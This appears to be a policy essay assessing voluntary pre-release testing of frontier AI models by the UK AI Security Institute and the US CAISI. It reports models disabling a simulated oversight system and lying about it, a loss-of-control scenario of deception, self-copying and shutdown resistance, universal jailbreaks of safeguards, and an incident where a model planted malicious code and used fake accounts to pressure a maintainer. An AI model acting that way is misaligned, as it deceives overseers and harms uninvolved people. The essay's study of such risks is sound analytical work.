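# Can voluntary testing of AI models address catastrophic risks?

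## Advisory testing and the extreme risks it is asked to catch

Developers can decline advisory testing of their AI models, and its findings do not legally bind them. It is the main way governments examine the most capable general-purpose models before the public can use them. A government body such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets early access to a model, looks for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, and tells the developer what it found. The developer then decides whether to release the model. The usual alternative is mandatory pre-deployment testing, which the law requires and which may or may not come with a power to block release.

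Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer is free to release the model anyway. What happens next depends mostly on factors outside the test: the developer's own safety policy, its fear of lawsuits and bad press, how close its competitors are, and whether any official with authority hears about the result. The developer may well fix the problem, since few companies want to be responsible for helping a terrorist, but it isn't required to, and no one else can fix it.

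### Four routes to extreme harm

An extreme risk is a risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Published definitions set slightly different thresholds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, sets the threshold at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, and also counts political disruption such as a war between states. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for handling dangerous models defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. That last condition matters more to testers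 than the exact threshold. A model that only repeats what a search engine already offers does not meet it, so testers have to measure the model's help against a baseline, and the result depends on the baseline they choose.

The simplest way a model could contribute to a catastrophe is by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A malicious person with little training could ask a model how to obtain a pathogen, order the materials, and get the model's help when the lab work fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The report also notes that the need for equipment and regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures are still obstacles for a novice, and that nobody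 has a good estimate of how much they reduce the risk.

In a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a model finds an unknown flaw in software that a power grid or payment network relies on, writes code to exploit it, and helps the attacker avoid detection long enough to shut the system down. Defenders want the same skill to find and repair flaws, so restricting it is awkward.

Loss of control could happen without a malicious user. In this scenario, a model acquires a goal that its developer did not intend, gives its overseers false information, copies itself to computers they do not run, and keeps operating when they try to switch it off. According to Bengio and colleagues, the model would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against its overseers, and a working environment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about the likelihood, with some considering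 human extinction a plausible outcome and others considering the whole scenario implausible.

The harm from AI-accelerated AI development is less direct. A developer that uses a model to speed up its AI research could build a model with one of the abilities above before its safeguards, or anyone's tests, are ready. Shevlane and colleagues listed AI development among the dangerous capabilities in 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since added it to their safety policies. Testing before release is poorly suited to this risk because the dangerous use is the developer's own internal deployment, which can begin months before release.

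### What the tests can show

Capability evaluations measure the best performance testers can get from a model. Some use sets of expert questions, and others use practical tasks such as finding flaws in software. Uplift studies take more work. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with only the internet, and researchers compare the results. Since nobody can lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon, researchers substitute harmless procedures of similar difficulty, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Early uplift studies found small effects or none. A later one, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that models without safeguards helped substantially. The early studies had small samples and used weaker models, and both probably contributed to the difference.

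A high score on a capability evaluation shows that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because scores depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, extra training and computing power. Outside groups have reportedly got more hacking ability from some models than pre-deployment tests had recorded by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If a tester has only a week and a small computing budget, the results partly reflect those limits.

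In safeguard tests, the testers assume that the model has the dangerous ability and try to get past the protections around it, which include the model's trained refusals and the filters on its inputs and outputs. If they succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, and the developer can often fix it before release. A purely advisory finding therefore has the best chance of changing something in this kind of testing. Failure to find a weakness proves little, because the outcome depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools they have.

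Tests of a model's own tendencies, which Shevlane and colleagues call alignment evaluations, examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. When researchers gave models a goal to reach "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Such a test shows that a behaviour can occur under particular conditions, but it gives little evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. It also becomes less informative as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use.

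To combine the results, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it has harmful tendencies. Weak safeguards are a nuisance in a model below that threshold, but for a model above it, preventing extreme harm depends entirely on the safeguards and the model's behaviour, which are also the two things that tests establish least firmly.

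### Thresholds

Risk thresholds help turn test results into decisions. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which stated precautions must follow. It is set in advance because a company with a finished model and a launch date is badly placed to decide calmly how much danger is too much. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), a comparison of company safety policies by a research group that tests AI models, looked for capability thresholds and three kinds of response: protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, limiting misuse after release, and halting release if those protections are not ready.

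The 2025 versions of these policies differed a good deal. OpenAI's required safeguards for models at its "High" level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. At its "Critical" level, for models that could open unprecedented routes to such harm, OpenAI would halt further development until protections were adequate. Meta's policy ruled out releasing models at its own "High" level. Aviation and nuclear power normally use numerical probabilities of harm, but few of these policies gave one.

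These thresholds have affected how companies release models. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. It released the model with the stronger protections anyway. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent. No law required either company to be cautious when it was unsure, so these decisions are about the best evidence available that voluntary thresholds can work. But the evidence comes from two companies, each of which chose the threshold, interpreted the tests and made the decision itself. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking such decisions before release.

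### From a test to a prevented harm

For testing to prevent a harm, four things have to happen in order:

1. The developer submits the model, early enough and with enough access for a serious test.
2. The test detects the danger.
3. The finding reaches someone who is able to act on it.
4. That person acts, by delaying the release, restricting it or strengthening the safeguards.

A legal duty can help most with submission, by requiring every developer above some size to hand over its models and specifying when. It can also help with reporting, by naming the authority that must receive a finding, setting a deadline and protecting employees who speak up. It can support action by giving an official the authority to stop a release or by punishing a developer that ignores a warning, but the official must still judge doubtful evidence while a large company objects.

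The law can help least with detection. It can pay for staff and computers, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulation might set a minimum period for evaluation before release. But no statute can make a test find a danger that testers do not yet know how to find. Because all four steps have to succeed, prevention can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Making a test compulsory therefore prevents nothing if the test misses the danger. Even an excellent voluntary test of one company's model does nothing about a competitor that did not take part.

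People arguing about "mandatory testing" often treat three separate questions as one: whether a developer must submit to testing, whether anyone publishes the results, and whether anyone can block release. In practice, one can exist without another. Developers commonly publish test results voluntarily in a "model card" alongside a new model. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to share information about risks, but neither requires an official's approval before release. A government could also block a model based on results it keeps secret, and it might have to keep the results of biological tests secret because the details would help an attacker. Under licensing, the strictest arrangement, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it, but the authority need not publish its reasons.

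The three measures also affect different steps. Compulsion gets developers to submit models, publication spreads the findings, and a power to block makes action possible even when the developer is unwilling. None of them does much directly for detection, which is the weakest step, so a proposal can sound tough without improving it.

### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

The present arrangements grew out of three sets of promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they committed to internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts, and to sharing information on managing risks with governments. The fact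 sheet does not give any government a right to test anything. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored the 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Results were worse on the items closest to advisory testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the kinds of risk that the commitments named, and only they got credit for sharing non-public information with government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commitments were worded so vaguely that the two scorers disagreed on about a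 quarter of their initial marks. The method is also strict, since a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence gets no credit for it. But that silence is part of the problem, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and outsiders could not tell such a company from one that did nothing.

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the final day of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, records that governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated, both before and after deployment. The leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI took part in the session. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its first task was to prepare to assess the following year's models. The UK Government presented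 these steps as a move away from companies alone deciding whether their models were safe. That was a fair description of the change in testing, but it overstated the change in who decides, because the statement gave governments no say over release.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to assess risks before deployment and set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds, which is the strongest promise in any of the three documents. However, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. Companies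 are to consider the results of outside tests, also as appropriate. In the UK Government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed them and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### The case for each kind of testing

Advisory testing is attractive because it is fast. The best models improve from month to month and major legislation takes years, but a developer and an institute can agree to testing without a statute, and they can change the methods just as quickly. Legal rules that decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training can go out of date, because developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when they run.

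Shevlane and colleagues point out that a developer's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than outsiders get through the customer interface. Testers want some of that knowledge. A company may share it if it expects help in return, but may let its lawyers decide what testers see if it expects a penalty. Wang and colleagues make the related point that voluntary measures let companies aim at something other than minimising legal risk. If this is right, mandatory testing could cover more models but test each one less well.

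The first argument for mandatory testing is that some developers will not volunteer. If the companies most willing to take part are also the most careful ones, advisory testing will look successful and still miss the models that most need it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. A rule that binds both companies removes that disadvantage, at least within one country's reach. Voluntary commitments also carry no penalty for companies that ignore them. Wang and colleagues list the ways a company can respond: decline to join, join and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do it in a way that nobody can verify. They add that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of later work for the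 international safety report, likewise describes companies' implementation of their safety policies as mixed and hard to verify from outside.

Supporters of advisory testing argue mostly about how well tests detect risks, while supporters of mandatory testing argue mostly about whether developers submit their models and whether anyone acts on the results, so both could be correct. A law could require developers to submit models but let testers choose the methods, which would keep some of the flexibility of advisory testing, though perhaps not the candour. How much compulsion would reduce candour is the hardest thing to predict, and Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that most policies of either kind were too recent to have produced much evidence. It would count against advisory testing if a developer refused a test or released a model over a tester's serious objection, and against mandatory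 testing if a developer gave testers only what the statute names.

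## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by invitation

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. It started with £100 million, and by 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Advisory testing should have its best chance of working at an institute with these resources.

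The institute has no legal power to demand a model from anyone. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but stressed that it is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

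### From agreement to report

Testing starts with an agreement with the developer. According to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), by the end of 2025 the UK government had memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with UK AISI, and the institute had a research partnership with Google DeepMind. A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court. The developer still decides for each model whether to give access and how early.

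The institute's testers choose from several methods. The cheapest are sets of questions and hacking puzzles that software can grade. Longer tasks ask the model to write a laboratory protocol or work through a simulated computer network. Specialists also attack the model's safeguards, and the institute runs uplift studies. The institute usually runs each automated task ten times per model, because a model can pass once and fail the next time. It compares the scores with those of human experts and also checks models against the developers' own risk thresholds. The testers then report their findings to the developer.

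The public learns much less. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of results from more than 30 systems. The institute sensibly withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. It also chose not to compare named models or developers, so readers learn that basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, but not whose systems they were. Security doesn't obviously require withholding the names. The institute may have done so partly to keep being invited to test, and as a result the published findings put little pressure on any particular company.

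### What the institute has found

Some of the institute's most worrying results are in biology. In one study, people without expertise tried to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds rather than success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have. The institute rates feasibility on a ten-point scale, where any protocol scoring below five lacks an essential component. Laboratory staff have tried out selected protocols to check the scores.

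Much of the difficulty in making a virus comes after the protocol is written, in the lab. On questions about failed experiments, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. The AI Security Institute also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more determined novices may ask more questions. Even so, the biology findings together make it hard to argue that models only repeat what a search engine offers.

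By late 2025, the best models completed half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% two years earlier. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete at least one task that would normally need a human with ten years' experience. Models did worse when they had to carry out several steps in sequence. The institute simulated a network that took nine stages to attack and published results for the first three. Models were getting better at the easiest of these but mostly failed the other two. These figures cover models released up to October 2025 and are already old. By September 2026, OpenAI was classifying its Astra model as having "critical" cyber capability, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

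The safeguard tests are the most relevant to what voluntary arrangements can achieve. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of bypassing a model's protections that work across many kinds of harmful request, and found one for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known technique to get answers about biological misuse from one model, but doing the same with a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new attack. This roughly fortyfold difference in time comes from two systems in one of the best-defended areas, and the institute found far less progress elsewhere.

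More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The AI Security Institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. If that is right, the most important protection for a dangerous model depends on how much each company is willing to spend on it. The institute can point out when a company's effort is weak, but it has no power to require more.

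In July 2026 the institute discovered by accident that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a hacking evaluation. The model also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting the code. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed, though the institute called the incident serious and has since strengthened its containment and monitoring. A government that wants models tested for dangerous abilities before release needs a laboratory that can contain them, and the institute's containment failed in this case.

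### Did the findings change anything?

Beaumont says the institute's work on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and that such collaboration drove "concrete mitigations". Beaumont does not say which flaws were fixed, in which models, or whether the fixes came before release. The government's press release for the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also describes work with companies to strengthen safeguards only in general terms.

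OpenAI has been more specific, writing in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports while testing the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that these had led to engineering fixes and changes to its filters. This is the clearest example of the institute's influence on a developer's safeguards. OpenAI's account is believable, partly because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and nobody outside the two organisations can check whether it fixed everything the testers found or how well the fixes worked.

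The evidence suggests that when a developer wants to find weaknesses in its safeguards, a skilled government team can find some that the developer missed, and the developer will fix at least some of them. There is no public example of the institute persuading a company to hold back a model that the company wanted to release, but this proves little because such a case might have stayed confidential.

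### Early complaints about access

Doubts about access arose within months of the Bletchley Park summit. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee had raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get some models before release. According to Tech Monitor, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. This mild remedy would have needed no new law, and the public would have learned which models the institute had not seen.

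The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year showed why such a list would help. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. They objected to the late publication and the lack of detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous safety checks, some of them by UK AISI.

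Google replied that the institute had tested the model, but did not say whether it did so before the public got access. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on transparency than on testing, because the Seoul text does not plainly oblige companies to give every model to a government before release. Google could therefore publish late, test on its own schedule and still maintain that it had kept its word, and nobody had the authority to rule on whether it had. A duty to publish the date on which testers received each model would have settled the question of timing.

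### September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and restricted it to approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model. Its announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the US government on extending access to international partners. The Cabinet Office avoided the question by responding that UK AISI was still collaborating closely with companies, "including Anthropic". Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, so it had not lost access to every company's models.

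A White House request explains Anthropic's exclusion of UK AISI better than the suspicion that the company resented the publicity over the July incident. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor connected it with the institute's findings. Politico later reported, on 24 September, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The background to the request was Executive Order 14409, the US framework for early government review of the most capable models.

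A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, "because they're American companies". According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company would discuss the request, with Anthropic turning down Politico and OpenAI turning down Bloomberg. Neither outlet got a reply from the White House.

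Mythos 5.1 is the only model that was certainly withheld. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to it. The reports also point to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The institute probably lacked access to these three before release, but this is not established. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the White House request with these launches, but neither company confirmed the connection.

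Accounts also differ on how much choice the companies had. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, while Politico and Reuters described a request. The difference may have mattered little, because the US had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic knew that refusing a request could lead to more restrictions.

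The stoppage was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without falling out with Washington. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Access has reportedly resumed in the sense that the US no longer objects, but neither Reuters nor Butcher reported that the institute had received Mythos 5.1, and the companies can still refuse for their own reasons.

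Waiting for an American test first could be reasonable. If a model can find serious flaws in government systems, its home government has good reason to patch them before anyone else, even an ally, gets a copy. But a delay of a few weeks can use up the time in which a pre-release test is useful. Britain would then be testing a model that the public already had, too late for the developer to hold it back.

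### The promised law

The Labour government took office in 2024 intending to make these arrangements legally binding. Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the developers' commitments mandatory, according to the campaign group ControlAI. In its reply to the Commons science committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies building the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so even the promised statute might have made the institute a permanent legal body without giving it the right to demand a model.

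Officials drafted a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. By November 2026 there was still no law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. It recommended action on all ten, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

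Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead internationally but was struggling to agree how far its own rules should go. In October Narayan prepared a speech arguing that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The same month the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes such a clause and ministers use it for frontier models, the government would have a legal means of getting the access that UK AISI now has to request, though it would still have to persuade foreign companies to comply.

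On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The argument, also set out in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), is that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law alone would have limited effect and might lead developers to keep their newest models out of the country.

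The risk is real, and it is larger for Britain than for the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. A company facing a British testing requirement could launch everywhere else first, which would leave British businesses and security agencies behind without reducing the danger from abroad. But this defence of the voluntary system is weaker than it was before September. Britain had no such law, good relations with the companies and perhaps the best testing institute in the world, yet it still lost early access to at least one of the most capable models because of a decision in Washington. It regained access by lobbying. A British law could have required developers to show test results before selling a model in Britain, which would have given them a commercial reason to argue the institute's case, though it could not have compelled the White House to agree.

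## CAISI in the United States: testing under agreements with five developers

The White House had wanted American testers to see new models before British testers did. The American civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a science agency in the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and helps industry write standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and CAISI, like UK AISI, gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

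### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It soon ran a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the institute its new name and a new mission. Slides from NIST (2025) describe CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told it to look for backdoors in the systems of foreign adversaries and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. CAISI therefore still tests for dangerous abilities, but it must now also promote the industry it tests. This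 may help it get access, since companies have less to fear from an ally, but it may also make CAISI less willing to embarrass them. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding.

The name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The agency's mission is much the same. It says on its current NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, that it will focus on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not list loss of control or AI-accelerated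 AI development, and the word "demonstrable" may make them harder to include.

### What the agreements cover

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. Amazon and Meta, which signed the White House commitments in 2023, are not among the five. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

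Most public information about the terms comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the developers, who "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use weapons knowledge they could not show a company's ordinary staff. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. This should help findings reach people who understand them, though the agreements give none of these people the power to stop a release.

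NIST did not mention any duty to submit every model, a minimum testing period or a power to block releases. It described the expected results as "voluntary product improvements". As far as outsiders can tell, a developer could submit one model and skip the next without breaking its agreement.

NIST also did not disclose how much notice CAISI gets before a launch, how much computing power the developer provides, whether CAISI can publish a finding over the developer's objection, or how either side can end the agreement. Notice and computing power matter a great deal for detection because they limit how much elicitation the testers can do.

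### Why testers want a model without its safeguards

A capability evaluation gives no credit when a model refuses a question about nerve agents, so the score does not show whether the model could have answered it. Testers therefore ask for a version that attempts to answer such questions.

A model's trained refusals are model-level safeguards, and the filters on its inputs and outputs are system-level safeguards. A developer can switch off the filters for a tester fairly easily, but removing the refusals requires changing the model.

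Testers learn most from running both the version stripped of safeguards and the version the developer plans to release. If only the stripped version succeeds at a dangerous task, safety depends on the safeguards, and testers should spend their remaining time attacking them. Testing the stripped version also gives a better idea of what a thief would get by stealing the model's weights, since the separate filters would stay on the developer's servers.

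CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used this approach on American models included for comparison with a Chinese one. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. With system-level safeguards off, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the possible milestones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 40.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38.1%. CAISI then gave ten of the tasks to models with the safeguards that ordinary users face, and counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it.

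The stripped versions in these tests still had their trained refusals, so the scores may understate what someone could do after stealing the weights and training the refusals away. CAISI's unpublished tests may have included models without refusals.

A model without safeguards is more dangerous than anything the developer sells, and the developer has to trust the government to keep it secure. The argument that compelling developers makes them less candid seems strongest here. A law could require developers to hand over a model without safeguards, but it would have to define one, and a reluctant company could turn off the filters, leave the trained refusals in place and say that it had complied.

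### Chinese models that anyone can download

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement because the developer has published the weights. For example, after the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

CAISI combines results from different tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, based on which models solve which tasks. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's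 chance from 50% to about 91%.

By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the spring, it estimated that American models usually led Chinese ones by about eight months. These comparisons are too few to show that the gap is closing, but they suggest that a dangerous ability in an American model may appear in a free, downloadable model within months.

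The GLM-5.2 assessment also tested Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI used an unpublished benchmark, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. An outside tester with private questions can usefully correct a company's account of its product even without authority over the company.

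GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve much the same skills without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Its safeguards offer limited protection because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove them.

A month later CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and was updated on 12 August. The main exercise was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the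 most capable American models, which again ran without system-level safeguards.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks should be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of these attempts. The institutes could only warn people about the planned release. An American or British testing law would also have had trouble stopping it, because Moonshot is in China and model weights are easy to copy.

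Small differences between scores probably mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one, although the model and the set of flaws were the same.

### More than 40 evaluations on about $15 million

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The count may include several evaluations of the same model, and NIST's wording covers tests both before and after release. NIST lists only a handful of published assessments of particular models. If the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month.

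The best public account of CAISI's budget comes from IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money. IFP put CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The president's budget request for 2027 would raise this to $27 million. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the administration had asked would cost $84 million. The higher estimate depends on IFP's own assumptions about staffing, but even the lower one is well above CAISI's 2026 funding.

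IFP did not give a current staff count, but it assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, less than half the technical staff of UK AISI, and leave nothing for computing power or outside contracts. IFP calculated that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million a year.

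CAISI's published assessments give some idea of how well it keeps up with new models. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had launched the more capable Kimi K3 the day before. The Kimi K3 assessment took only a week, but the two institutes ran a narrower set of tests and based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. While CAISI was following these Chinese releases, the five American developers were launching their own models, including at least three on 22 September. With this budget, CAISI can probably test the most important models quickly or a few of them thoroughly, but it seems unlikely to manage both.

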